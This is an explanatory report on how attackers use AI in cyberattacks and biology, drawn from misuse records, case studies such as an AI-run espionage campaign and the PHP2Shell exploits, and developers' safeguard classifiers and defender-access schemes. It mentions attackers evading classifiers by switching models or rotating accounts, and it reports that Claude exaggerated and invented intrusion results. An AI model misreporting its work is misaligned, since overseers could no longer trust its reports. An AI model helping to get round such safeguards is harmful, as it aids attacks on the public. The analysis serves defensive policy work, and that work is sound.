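Automated laboratories could spare novices from doing the laboratory work by hand. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI systems turn a written request into an experiment and run the equipment. People still built the laboratory, prepared its supplies and stepped in when equipment failed, and its demonstrations did not involve living cells. Turner notes that the work does not show that novices could do anything dangerous with it. OpenAI has published a test of how much of a laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra can carry out alone, but that laboratory was simulated (*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, Turner, 2026).

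A bigger effect in the laboratory would increase the danger, but by a smaller factor. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold uplift. One possible reason is that laboratory skill is only one of the obstacles, and the trial left out most of the others.

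### How far the comparison with hacking goes

Hacking tests showed a similar gap between solving exercises and completing whole attacks, but that gap closed within months because a model can carry out a cyberattack itself, running commands, reading the results and trying again. In Active Site's trial, the model could only advise a person, who might misunderstand the advice, ignore it or make a mistake in the lab.

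Retries are also much faster on a computer. GPT-6.2 Astra's median attack on the hardest British test network took 15.4 hours, so one copy of the model could make about 87 attempts in the eight weeks that Active Site's novices had. If each attempt has a 5 percent chance of success and the attempts are independent, 87 of them give a 99 percent chance of at least one success. With the same 5 percent chance per attempt, a novice whose experiment takes a week gets eight attempts and a 34 percent chance of at least one success. Each failed experiment also uses up supplies, and work with a dangerous organism could infect the person doing it.

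A hacker usually learns quickly whether a command has worked, but a laboratory result can take days and may not show which step went wrong. Aum's members released their material several times without finding out what was wrong with it, and even after the interviews, analysts can only say which explanation is most likely. An AI that could diagnose failures from a description or a photograph would help, but in the Active Site trial, 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture.

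Hackers can buy much of the skill they lack as finished tools, so AI has to improve on what is already for sale. Nobody can sell a biologist's manual skill in this way, and suppliers of some materials can check who is ordering, as DNA synthesis companies sometimes do. Biological novices therefore have fewer substitutes for expertise, and good AI advice would be more useful to them than to hackers if the other obstacles did not remain.

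The comparison is poor for novices who want to break into an ordinary company, since they need no materials and can let a model do the work. It is better for states planning sabotage. The makers of Stuxnet also needed tacit knowledge, a physical replica of their target, and people with very different skills working together in secret. AI might make this secret teamwork easier in both fields. If one person with a good model can do the work of several specialists, a secret programme can recruit fewer people, which leaves fewer who might talk. The trials of AI in biology can't test this, because every participant worked alone.

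## Records of how attackers have used AI

Experiments measure what AI can do under conditions that researchers choose, while records of misuse come from real attackers, who pick their own targets and often already have other tools. AI companies collect these records when they investigate and ban accounts, and security companies collect them when they clean up after intrusions or find a server that an attacker has left open to the internet.

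Such records can show where attackers used AI without showing whether it helped or removed a limit. Suppose a company's logs show that a ransomware group had a model write its phishing emails. The group evidently used AI for delivery, but whether AI helped depends on how many more people fell for the model's emails than for the group's old ones. Even if twice as many did, delivery may not have been the limiting stage, because a group that already had more stolen logins than it could use would earn no more than before.

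A log is enough to show that an attacker used AI at a given stage. To show that AI helped, someone has to compare the attacker's results at that stage with what the same attacker would have achieved without it. To find out whether that stage had been the limit, they have to compare whole attacks, because removing a limit should let attackers complete more attacks or reach new victims. Published records contain a lot of evidence that attackers use AI and some hints that it helps them, but they rarely cover enough of an attack to identify the limit.

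### The 832 banned accounts

The most detailed public record comes from Anthropic. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised each account's activity, identified the techniques used and matched them to ATT&CK, which had 14 tactics at the time. This produced 13,873 observations, with some in every tactic.

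| What the account used AI for | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Evading defences, by any technique | 84.4% |
| Developing malware | 67.3% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a victim's computer | 55.9% |
| Impairing security tools | 54.9% |
| Lateral movement | 6.5% |

Lateral movement, privilege escalation, exfiltration and impact together made up 8.7 percent of the observations. Guru and colleagues conclude that attackers use AI mostly to prepare, and much less once they are inside a network and have to adapt to what they find.

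The figure for collecting data looks like an exception, since attackers collect data after they break in. But many of these users were probably writing data-stealing programs in advance. The ATT&CK label describes what the code is for, and someone can write code for a late stage of an attack without ever reaching it.

Several things could explain why only 54 of the 832 accounts (6.5 percent) used Claude for lateral movement. Most of the account holders may never have got into a network. If only 100 did, 54 would be more than half of the people who had a use for such help. Others may have moved through networks by hand or with ordinary scripts. Claude may have refused to help, or attackers may have switched to another company's model. The study doesn't give the number of attackers who reached this stage, so we can't tell whether they found AI bad at lateral movement or had no need for it.

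### A risk score that adds

Guru and colleagues also gave every account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score adds components for the attacker's threat profile, how much the model contributed to the harm the user wanted, and the observed or potential impact. The models of attack success described earlier multiply their components instead.

Suppose each component could contribute up to 33 points (the numbers are invented). Someone with clear criminal intent uses Claude to build working malware, scoring 30 for the threat profile and 30 for the model's contribution. Investigators know of no victim and see no sign of where the malware might go, so the impact score is 0. Adding the scores gives 60, whereas multiplying them would give 0. Addition suits Anthropic's purpose because it wants to notice this person before there is a victim.

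A total score is a poor guide to success because it hides a failure at a necessary stage. A person could score 60 without getting into any network they tried. Someone who scores 60 is also not necessarily twice as likely to succeed as someone who scores 30. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that the scores do not predict success and describe them as a measure of how concerning a case is.

The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half of the year to 56 percent in the second. The share of accounts above a fixed line can rise a lot when scores rise only a little. If the scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, an increase of about 6 points in the average would produce this change.

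Guru and colleagues concede that some of the increase may also come from better detection, but they think attackers' behaviour changed as well. Between the two halves, use of AI to find accounts inside a victim's network rose 8.9 percent and automated exfiltration rose 6.2 percent, while capability development, which is mostly malware, fell 12 percent and phishing fell 8.6 percent. These shifts are modest, and the most common techniques hardly changed. The typical account used AI for 16 techniques in both halves.

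Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a summary of the study, goes further and concludes that AI can now carry out work inside networks for less sophisticated attackers who previously lacked the knowledge to do it. That would be capability uplift at the stage where novices used to get stuck. The shift in the accounts is consistent with this, but the published results don't include how many of the less skilled users completed an intrusion, or how many could have done so without Claude.

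Lateral movement was the strongest marker of a high-risk account. The 54 accounts that used AI for it had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Part of this gap may come from the scoring method, which gives its highest risk weights to techniques of this kind.

### What the weak link with skill means

Technical skill is part of the risk score, so Guru and colleagues removed it before measuring its correlation with the rest of the score. The correlation was only 0.28, which means differences in skill account for roughly 8 percent of the variation in the other components. The number of techniques correlated about as weakly with risk, at 0.27. The least skilled users averaged about 16 techniques and the most skilled about 20.

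A beginner can ask AI for help with lateral movement as easily as an expert can, so a list of requests will look similar for both, though their results may be very different. A novice who asks for 16 things and fails at the second has the same breadth in that list as a professional who carries out all 16. The similarity could mean that AI has made skill less important, but the requests alone don't establish this.

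The way accounts entered the study could also have weakened the correlation. Suppose 800 people misuse a model. Of the 400 who are skilled, 300 are high risk in other respects, and of the 400 who are unskilled, only 100 are. The correlation between skill and other risk is 0.5. If the company bans everyone who is skilled or high risk, but only a tenth of those who are neither, it bans 530 people, and the correlation among them is about zero.

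These numbers are invented, and the real selection effect may be much smaller. But Guru and colleagues chose accounts with enough detail to analyse, which probably favours users who did something conspicuous. The weak correlation is a good reason for Anthropic not to rely on skill when deciding which banned accounts deserve attention, but it is much weaker evidence that skill no longer affects who succeeds.

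### What Google has seen

Google's Threat Intelligence Group catalogued 12,000 attempts to misuse AI, which Rodriguez and colleagues at DeepMind used to draw up their basket of typical attacks. The collection is far larger than Anthropic's and was a sensible basis for deciding which attacks to study. But because it records attempts, it is a poor basis for estimating how often AI made an attack work.

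Google Threat Intelligence Group's regular threat reports give a better idea of how attackers' use of AI has changed. In November 2025, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) described attackers who had moved beyond productivity gains and were deploying malware that used AI to change its behaviour while running. Three months later, the group was still reporting productivity gains, mainly in reconnaissance, deceiving people and developing malware.

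By May 2026 attackers had begun to give AI longer sequences of work. That month's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) reports that they still used AI most often for research and troubleshooting, as other users do. APT45, a North Korean group, had sent a model thousands of repetitive requests to analyse known flaws and check exploits for them. Google thinks the resulting stock of exploits would have been impractical to manage without AI. This is weak evidence that AI gave the group real help, but it concerns only the size of the stock, and a state that already had enough exploits for its targets might gain little from more.

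The same edition describes the first zero-day exploit that Google believes criminals developed with AI. The criminals planned to use it on a large scale, but Google found it first and worked with the software's maker to deal with it. This may have prevented the attack. The exploit got around two-factor authentication, but the criminals would still have needed a valid username and password for every account.

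Google inferred the use of AI from the code, which contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity rating. These are good evidence that a model wrote the script but weaker evidence that it found the flaw, since a person could have found the flaw and asked AI to write the script. Google argues that the flaw, a contradiction in the program's logic, is of a type that models are good at spotting and conventional scanners tend to miss. That makes it plausible, though not certain, that a model found it.

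The next edition came out in September 2026. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* takes its title from a remark by John Hultquist, the group's chief analyst, who also thinks AI has benefited all of these actors' operations. If he is right that all attackers use AI, its use no longer helps to explain why one attack succeeded and another failed.

CyberInsider reports that, as of the September findings, Google had not seen anyone run a fully autonomous system that both discovered zero-days and exploited them against real targets. One espionage group linked to China had tried to build an agent for exploring targets but had not succeeded, so state backing evidently did not guarantee that the group could make AI work.

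By November, Google was saying that the era of autonomous attacks had arrived. *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) describes an AI system that studied software updates, worked out which flaws they fixed and attacked computers that did not yet have them. It could do this without a person directing each step. This is consistent with the September finding, because the system targeted flaws that the software's makers had already fixed.

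Google's researchers found stolen data on the same server, so some of the operator's attacks had probably worked. Google did not disclose the number of victims. Hultquist said attackers were mostly still exploiting known, unfixed problems, but much faster and on a larger scale.

### Four cases from novice to state

Individual cases give more detail about how attackers and AI divided the work. Anthropic described three of these four and Google the other.

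| Case | Tier | What AI did | What people did | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware seller, 2025 | Novice | Wrote and repaired the malware | Advertised and sold it | Packages on sale for $400 to $1,200 |
| Data extortion, 2025 | Uncertain | Reconnaissance, entry, password theft, choosing data, setting ransoms | Gave overall instructions | At least 17 organisations attacked |
| Mass password theft, 2026 | Mid-tier criminal | Planned, built and ran the campaign | Set the goal and supplied instructions | Thousands of credentials in under six hours |
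| Espionage, disclosed in November 2025 | State-linked | Reconnaissance, exploitation, lateral movement, exfiltration | Chose targets and made a few key decisions | Break-ins at government and infrastructure targets in several countries |

#### The ransomware seller and the extortionist

Anthropic's threat report of August 2025 contains the two cases with the least skilled attackers. In one, a ransomware seller based in Britain seemed unable to write or fix essential parts of the product, such as the encryption, without Claude. If Anthropic judged the seller's ability correctly, this is an unusually clear example of capability uplift at a single stage.

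But criminals could already buy ransomware, so AI added one more supplier to the market. It removed the seller's limit, which was being unable to make ransomware, but may have done little about the limits on customers.

It is harder to tell whether the extortionist was a novice or an experienced criminal. Claude did work at nearly every technical stage, then analyzed victims' financial records and suggested how much to demand, sometimes more than $500,000. Anthropic presented the case as one person doing the work of a criminal team. If that person was a novice, AI supplied skill at several stages at once, which novices seem to need, judging by the arithmetic of attack chains. An experienced criminal working alone would mainly have saved time.

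A demand for $500,000 also doesn't show how much the attackers earned. Someone still had to persuade the victims to pay and then launder the money. Ransom calculations and well-written threats might help with persuasion, but a model's logs end before the cash-out.

#### The six-hour campaign

The Google Threat Intelligence Group's September 2026 report describes an example of a mid-tier attack. A criminal seeking money used a coding chatbot and prepared instructions to plan, build and run a mass theft of login details. AI agents managed the scanning and fixed errors as they arose. The attack ran on another victim's cloud computers, so the traffic came from a legitimate address.

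The published accounts differ on how the campaign began. The opening of ITPro's article says the attackers also used AI agents to compromise the cloud system, while CyberInsider says the attacker broke in and then set up the agents. If a person broke in, AI took over only after the criminal had passed the entry stage for the first victim.

According to CyberInsider, Google considered the operation's speed and independence significant but found no new hacking technique in it. The operation is therefore an example of volume uplift, at least for an attacker who already knew how to steal passwords. ITPro notes that attacks of this scale and speed usually come from larger groups with more resources, so AI may also have replaced helpers the criminal could not have hired.

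Neither account covers what happened to the stolen credentials. They may have been worth little if they were as hard to turn into money as stolen bank logins used to be. On another server, Google found a system for organising and checking more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including logins for cloud and AI services. The operator had apparently stolen so many that sorting them had become a separate task.

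#### The espionage campaign and its critics

Anthropic attributed the campaign it disclosed in November 2025 to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group connected Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to ordinary security-testing tools and had it carry out the attack itself instead of giving advice. In its original report, Anthropic counted about 30 targets and a small number of successful intrusions, and estimated that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign.

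The case got the maximum risk score of 100 in the later study of banned accounts. It involved 30 techniques across 13 tactics, which was comparable to dozens of medium-risk accounts, and several low-risk accounts used more than 30 techniques. Guru and colleagues think the case differed because the group had built a system that let Claude go from one stage to the next and decide for itself what to do.

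Outside researchers questioned the 80 to 90 percent figure almost immediately. Dan Tentler, a security specialist quoted by Ars Technica, doubted that attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else did. Others complained that Anthropic had published no technical traces that would let defenders check the account or look for the same intruders. Anthropic also has a commercial stake in the account, which could help its business by showing that its model is powerful or hurt it by showing that the model was misused.

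Some of the criticism is compatible with Anthropic's own account. The company reported that Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by claiming to have obtained logins that did not work, so people had to check the results. The percentage also depends on what one counts. If a person spends ten minutes choosing the right target and an AI runs a thousand commands, the AI has done nearly all of the actions but perhaps not the most important part.

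Taken at face value, the estimate means that people did between a tenth and a fifth of the work. The same staff could then handle five to ten times as many targets, assuming that their remaining tasks took an average amount of time and that checking Claude's mistakes added little. That could ease a real limit on how many operations an intelligence service can run if it has many targets and few operators. A state-sponsored team could presumably have carried out most of the same steps by hand, so the estimate doesn't show that any of these intrusions had been beyond the group's ability.

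The group behind the campaign ran it through an American company's servers, and the company noticed. AI may therefore have saved the spies labour at several stages but made it harder for them to stay hidden, a drawback the percentage doesn't measure.

### The PHP flaws

On 21 October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language behind WordPress and many other web platforms, released fixes for two critical flaws that could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. Security researchers had found the flaws with the help of AI. Everyone learned of the flaws at the same time, and many people expected attackers to exploit them on a huge scale before most server owners could install the fixes. *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) describes the worldwide rush to install them.

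Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*, reports that the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts to exploit PHP2Shell by 22 October, but that German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked. Amazon found attempts going back to 17 October, before the news broke.

Patching can't explain the failures in those first days, because owners had fixed only about 2 percent of the affected PHP services. As of 22 October, more than 41 million services on the internet were running affected versions and about 1 million were running a fixed one, according to *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow* (Greig, 2026).

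The obstacle was turning a known flaw into an exploit that worked reliably on real servers. Greig's sources said most of the published exploits worked only in laboratory conditions, because ordinary servers have a standard protection that makes the layout of a computer's memory hard to predict. The security company VulnCheck found a way past this protection, but described the work as far from trivial and knew of no other public or commercial exploit that could do the same.

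Marcus Hutchins, the researcher known as MalwareTech, told Greig that this protection was not a significant barrier to exploitation in general but did hinder mass exploitation. An attacker with one target can prepare for that system, but an exploit meant for a million servers has to work on many different systems, and any difference between them can make it fail.

A week later there was evidence of a more careful attacker. Greig (2026), in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*, describes a campaign that the security company Dream attributes to a Chinese group. The attackers had their own version of the exploit, tailored to one make of firewall, and combined it with a second flaw to gain full control. They narrowed their targets step by step:

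| Point in the campaign | Number of firewalls |
|---|---|
| Found on the internet | About 19,000 |
| Left after a first selection | About 5,000 |
| On the final target list, in four countries | 240 |
| Compromised | 24 |
| Attacked further | 2 |

Even with a tailored exploit and a carefully chosen list of firewalls, the attackers got into only one in ten. On 22 of the 24 they breached, they only left a way back in. They concentrated on the other two, which seemed to belong to an organisation connected with the US government. Choosing those two out of 19,000 was a large part of the work, and a criminal group looking for any paying victim could have skipped that step.

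Dream found that the attackers had installed Claude Code and used Chinese AI models. Greig doesn't say what the AI did. It could have written the exploit, sorted the target list or translated an error message, so this is evidence only that the attackers used AI.

Few other successes were confirmed. The monitoring company GreyNoise had seen at least six by 29 October. *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026) reports that CISA had confirmed exploitation but the feared mass attacks had apparently not happened. On 3 December, *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) asked whether the security industry had overreacted.

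WannaCry and NotPetya used leaked NSA exploits that were finished tools, whereas in the PHP case the public learned about the flaws but did not get a dependable tool for using them. If this explanation is right, AI had made flaws easier to find, but the difficulty of building a reliable exploit still limited people who wanted to attack everyone at once.

Other explanations are possible. Criminals who can log in with stolen passwords may not have thought the PHP flaws worth the effort. Some owners, including Japanese banks, took their systems offline. Successful intruders may have gone unnoticed, particularly if they left a way back in and did nothing else. A good exploit could still appear. Hutchins pointed out that attackers were already scanning the internet for vulnerable servers, so several groups probably have lists of targets ready.

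It is also unclear how much credit AI deserves for the discovery. A small team of maintainers had known about the bug two years earlier, according to *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026). AI may still have brought the bug to the attention of people who would act on it.

### Which attackers the records miss

Anthropic can see only what people do with Claude. About 80 percent of the accounts in its study misused Claude Code, which helps explain why so many were writing malware. A fraudster who wants a convincing email can use almost any chatbot, even a free one. The 8.6 percent fall in phishing could mean that attackers lost interest in it or that they moved to other chatbots for it.

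Attackers who run a model themselves don't appear in any AI company's logs. ITPro reports that a Chinese-linked group hosted its own model on hijacked cloud systems during a campaign against US medical facilities. The NCSC also found cheap open models among the tools behind the rise in attacks in autumn 2026. If the most careful attackers are the most likely to run their own models, AI companies' records will be least complete for states and will make the typical attacker who uses AI look less capable than they are.

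The number of accounts may also differ from the number of people. Google's May report describes criminals who automate account creation and switch between accounts to get around usage limits. One person using several accounts could appear in Anthropic's data several times, and a state team sharing a login would appear once.

To learn how attackers use AI, security companies still depend on attacks that somebody noticed and on attackers' mistakes. Google learned about two of the AI systems described above because their operators had left a server exposed. A more careful operator with a better system would have been harder to find.

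Safeguards also distort the record, in both directions. If Claude refuses to help with lateral movement, users may stop asking, and the stage will look less important to attackers than it is. But if investigators count requests that Claude refused, the record will include attempts that gave the attacker no help. Guru and colleagues list techniques observed in account activity, but their published figures don't separate the requests Claude fulfilled from those it refused.

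Changes in safeguards make it harder to compare one year with the next. Anthropic now blocks some requests to its most capable models in real time, including those for help with ransomware development and mass data theft. If its next study finds less of either, attackers may no longer want that help, may be blocked from getting it, or may be using a competitor's model instead.

AI companies see what attackers asked for and incident responders see the damage, but either group seldom sees both. Matching their records for the same attacks would show how often AI's help led to a completed intrusion. Judging whether those attackers did better with AI would also require knowing how they fared before they had it, which criminals and spies don't publish.

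## Choosing the stages at which to place model safeguards

AI developers have to decide which requests to block, even though they lack complete records of how AI has helped attackers. They can't block everything that might help a hacker, because most security work is "dual use", meaning that attackers and defenders do the same things for different reasons. For example, testers who are paid to break into a company's network and report its weaknesses need much the same help from AI as a criminal would want.

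The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, suggests in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that companies identify the steps that are the greatest obstacles for attackers, then concentrate on preventing their models from helping with those steps. It adds that these bottlenecks can occur at any stage of an attack.

### Four tests for a stage

A stage can limit attackers and still be a poor place for a safeguard. Four questions help to decide:

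1. Does the stage limit the tier of attacker that the developer is worried about?
2. Does AI help with it, beyond what that attacker already has?
3. Can the developer tell harmful requests from legitimate ones?
4. Can the attacker get the same help elsewhere?

The invented figures in the earlier worked example show why the first two matter. AI raised the novice's chance of a successful attack on an ordinary company from 0.18 percent to 13 percent. A safeguard that removed only AI's help with moving inside the network would reduce that chance to about 1.5 percent. One that removed only AI's help with preparing would reduce it to about 7 percent. Neither safeguard would affect the state service, because AI hadn't improved its chances.

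A safeguard that fails the fourth test can lose much of this effect. Suppose the novice finds an unrestricted model that is worse at moving inside a network but still succeeds at it 60 percent of the time. The novice's overall chance of success is then almost 9 percent instead of 1.5 percent, and the safeguard has lost more than half of its effect.

The third test depends on the share of requests that are malicious as well as the accuracy of the filter. Developers usually filter requests with a classifier, a separate AI system that reads what users ask and what the model answers. Suppose a classifier blocks 95 percent of malicious requests and 2 percent of legitimate ones. If half of 1,000 requests for ransomware code are malicious, it blocks 475 malicious requests and ten legitimate ones. If only ten of 1,000 requests for help with moving through a network are malicious, it blocks nine or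 ten malicious requests and about 20 legitimate ones. The disruption to legitimate users is therefore minor compared with the abuse blocked at the ransomware stage, but serious at the network stage.

The table applies the tests to five stages. The entries are rough judgements, and those about states are the least certain.

| Stage | Whom does it limit? | Does AI help? | Can a developer recognise harmful requests? | Is the help available elsewhere? |
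|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws and writing exploits | Anyone attacking hardened targets or building a worm; few attackers at ordinary companies | Very much | Poorly for finding flaws, better for writing exploits | Yes for easy flaws, much less for the hardest |
| Writing malware | Some novices | Yes, mainly with speed | Well for ransomware, less well for tools that testers also use | Yes, criminals sell it |
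| Phishing | Few attackers, except in email fraud | Yes, with volume and language | Poorly | Yes, from almost any model |
| Work inside a network | Novices most, criminals less, states at well-defended targets | Very much on test networks, less certain on defended ones | Poorly, without knowing who authorised the work | Partly, from weaker models or hired specialists |
| Theft or extortion | Criminals when they turn access into money, spies when they look for the right documents | With sorting data and setting demands; little evidence on laundering | Well for extortion, poorly for sorting documents | Partly, from scripts and criminal services |

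Safeguards could probably limit novices most when they are working inside a network, but this is also one of the hardest stages at which to recognise an attacker. Requests to write ransomware are easier to recognise, and developers can block them with little effect on honest users. But blocking them does less to limit attackers, because criminals can buy ransomware instead. It mostly stops people like the British seller who could not write ransomware without Claude.

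Phishing does badly on three of the four tests when attackers use it only to get into a network. Email fraud is different because deceiving the victim is nearly the whole attack. A safeguard against email fraud would need to recognise a lie about an invoice, which has little to do with computer security.

### What Anthropic blocks

In June 2026 Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model with the abilities of Mythos. Anthropic later published the categories its classifiers use for cybersecurity requests, and these categories can be matched to stages of an attack.

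| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware and other malware, phishing that delivers malware, hiding from security tools, taking stolen data out | Block all of it |
| High-risk dual use | Breaking in, writing exploits, gaining higher privileges, lateral movement, finding flaws that other widely available models miss | Block it until Anthropic can limit access to known defenders |
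| Low-risk dual use | Gathering public information, finding flaws that other models or tools can find | Allow much of it, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign | Fixing known flaws, installing patches, reading logs, responding to incidents | Allow it |

Anthropic chose the prohibited category mainly by the third test, explaining that these activities are far more useful to attackers than to defenders. That test doesn't measure whether an activity limits attackers, and the firmest blocks include writing malware, which has seldom been a lasting obstacle. Blocking it may still be reasonable, since a block that barely inconveniences honest users is worth having even if it stops few attackers.

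The rule on finding flaws applies the fourth test. Anthropic wants to block Fable from finding flaws that other widely available models can't find, but it thinks defenders gain more than attackers when a model finds the rest. The rule therefore allows more whenever a competitor releases a better model. This is reasonable for each company on its own, but it lets the least careful developer partly decide what all the others will allow.

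These classifiers do not cover general financial crime or fraud without malware, although Anthropic has separate classifiers for some related topics. The cybersecurity safeguards therefore do not cover much of the cash-out stage, where many criminals used to get stuck.

When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic said its classifiers cover offensive tasks in general, as well as exploits, because models like Mythos can carry out many stages of an attack, including reconnaissance and lateral movement. With the classifiers on, Fable made no progress on the company's hacking tests, but those tests did not include attempts to get around the safeguards.

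In separate tests, outside researchers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal way around the classifiers without finding one, though Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short trial. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule such methods out. It aims to make them so slow and expensive that it can notice attackers before they do much harm. A determined state could afford that expense far more easily than a novice.

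When the classifiers block a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. The attacker loses the difference in capability between the two models, which may be large for a difficult exploit and close to nothing for a simple script. The older model also has safeguards. In an earlier support page for its Opus and Sonnet models, Anthropic lists ransomware code and mass data theft among the requests it blocks by default, and says that users can't apply online to have those blocks lifted.

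Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic has also changed its detection in response to the study of 832 banned accounts. It now covers more of the techniques that were common among high-risk accounts, and the company is developing ways to spot an AI that carries out many steps by itself. That pattern could reveal an attack even when no single step looks unusual.

### Separate access for defenders

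The third test is much easier when the developer knows who is asking. A request for help moving through a bank's network is routine from a tester the bank has hired but alarming from a stranger. Developers have therefore begun to sell or lend different versions of their models to different people.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, but organisations have to apply for Mythos. Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 60 percent fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and that Anthropic considers the new safeguards just as robust. If they are, the classifiers have become better at recognising honest users.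 The drop in blocked requests isn't enough to establish this, because a classifier that missed more attackers would also block fewer requests.

Defenders apply through a scheme whose current rules are set out in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. It has three levels:

| Level | Who can apply | Work it permits | Users and waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether flaws are real | No default limit for organisations; two days |
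| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits and attack tools | Up to 75; two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised tests of critical infrastructure, such as power grids | Up to 25; no set time, and the US government takes part in the review |

No level permits the most harmful goals, which are extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and physical damage. Lateral movement and exploits are available to people who can prove they need them. This division is sensible if the proof is reliable, but the Frontier Model Forum warns that people can fabricate credentials or change employers, and that some insiders at legitimate organisations are a threat.

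OpenAI has done something similar. When it was preparing to release GPT-6 Astra in September, it planned to give only a limited group of testers the model's full hacking ability (Fried, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*). In November it introduced a specialised model for security teams, trained to find exploitable flaws, develop fixes and stay within the limits that researchers set, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*. Security teams apply for it through Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for defenders.

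### Which attackers the thresholds name

Many developers also publish thresholds, which are levels of ability or harm at which they intend to take stronger precautions. Most thresholds don't specify which tier of attacker they are meant to guard against. The table follows the Frontier Model Forum's comparison of its members' policies as of January 2026, except for Anthropic, which changed its policy the next month.

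| Developer | Attacker named | What the threshold describes |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Moderately skilled, with roughly an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking | Help with discovering valuable new flaws and automating their exploitation |
| Anthropic | None | No cybersecurity threshold in its main safety policy since February 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | None | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add harm on a severe scale |
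| Meta | None | Automated break-ins at well-protected companies, critical zero-days, or fraud on a large scale |
| Microsoft, "High" | Low to medium skill | Meaningful help with highly disruptive or destructive attacks |
| Microsoft, "Critical" | Low skill, or an expert with ample resources | Help with exploiting major flaws, or with new ways to attack hardened targets |
| OpenAI, "High" and "Critical" | None | Attacks that a model can automate, or carry out by itself at the higher level |

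Amazon's threshold falls somewhere between novices and mid-tier criminals. Microsoft's covers both groups, and the second half of its "Critical" level could include states. The Forum observes that companies' policies generally contain little about highly skilled, well-resourced attackers, even though these attackers may be able to do the most harm.

It makes sense for OpenAI to leave the attacker out of its threshold. If a model can carry out a whole attack from a single instruction, the operator's skill matters less than the target's defences. But the threshold then depends on what counts as a "hardened" target, and the Forum finds limited agreement among companies on what good security is. Thresholds that refer to "significant" or "meaningful" help have the same problem. Two companies could find the same abilities in the same model and disagree about whether it had crossed the threshold.

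Anthropic's main policy does not commit the company to adding safeguards when a model reaches a given level of hacking ability, which is surprising given how much Anthropic blocks. Anterola and colleagues explain that an earlier version provisionally described dangerous hacking ability but left the exact threshold open, and that the February version dropped the category. Anthropic still tests for such abilities, and it has a separate compliance framework that, according to Jackson and colleagues, includes risk tiers for AI-enabled hacking. The safeguards on Fable are real, but Anthropic could probably loosen them without breaking a promise in its main policy.

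Jackson and colleagues criticise industry thresholds for resting on little evidence and for not specifying who would attack whom, and how. Without those details, a company can't tell which stage limits the attacker, and so can't tell whether crossing the threshold removes the limit. Meta's description of large-scale fraud comes closer than most to a particular crime, and it is the only one in the Forum's comparison that mentions fraud.

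### The argument for guarding the limiting stage

An attacker has to get through every stage, so a safeguard that reliably denies help at one necessary stage can stop the whole attack. Restricting only that stage also leaves defenders free to use AI for everything else, and the developer can test safeguards for one stage much more thoroughly than safeguards for fifteen.

How much protection a model needs depends on how much harm it could do. Anterola and colleagues estimated that offering a model like Mythos Preview to everyone would add $67.9 billion a year to losses from cybercrime. To bring that below $1 billion, a developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5 percent of what they would have with a public release. The $1 billion threshold comes from California's AI safety law, which applies it to a single incident rather than a year of attacks. The researchers offer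 the 1.5 percent figure as a target for auditors and don't claim that any existing programme meets it.

Even a perfect safeguard at one stage could miss such a target. In the worked example, denying the novice help with moving inside removes 89 percent of successful attacks. Denying help with getting in as well removes almost 98 percent, leaving the novice with about a 0.3 percent chance of success. Two imperfect safeguards at different stages may also be better than one very good one, provided they don't fail for the same reason. These are good reasons to start with safeguards at the limiting stage and then add them at other stages, which is roughly what Anthropic has done.

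### Objections and replies

The most common objection to safeguards is that they only delay attackers. Open-weight models are months behind the best restricted ones, anyone can run them without a developer monitoring them, and attackers already use them. If a developer stops its model from writing phishing emails, attackers can use free models that already write them well.

A delay can still be worth a lot. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window", a limited time in which to strengthen protections before advanced hacking abilities become widely available. If Anterola and colleagues' figure is roughly right, preventing half of the added harm for six months would save about $17 billion. The delay also recurs with each new generation of models. But if owners don't fix their systems before an open model catches up, the same attacks happen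 six months later.

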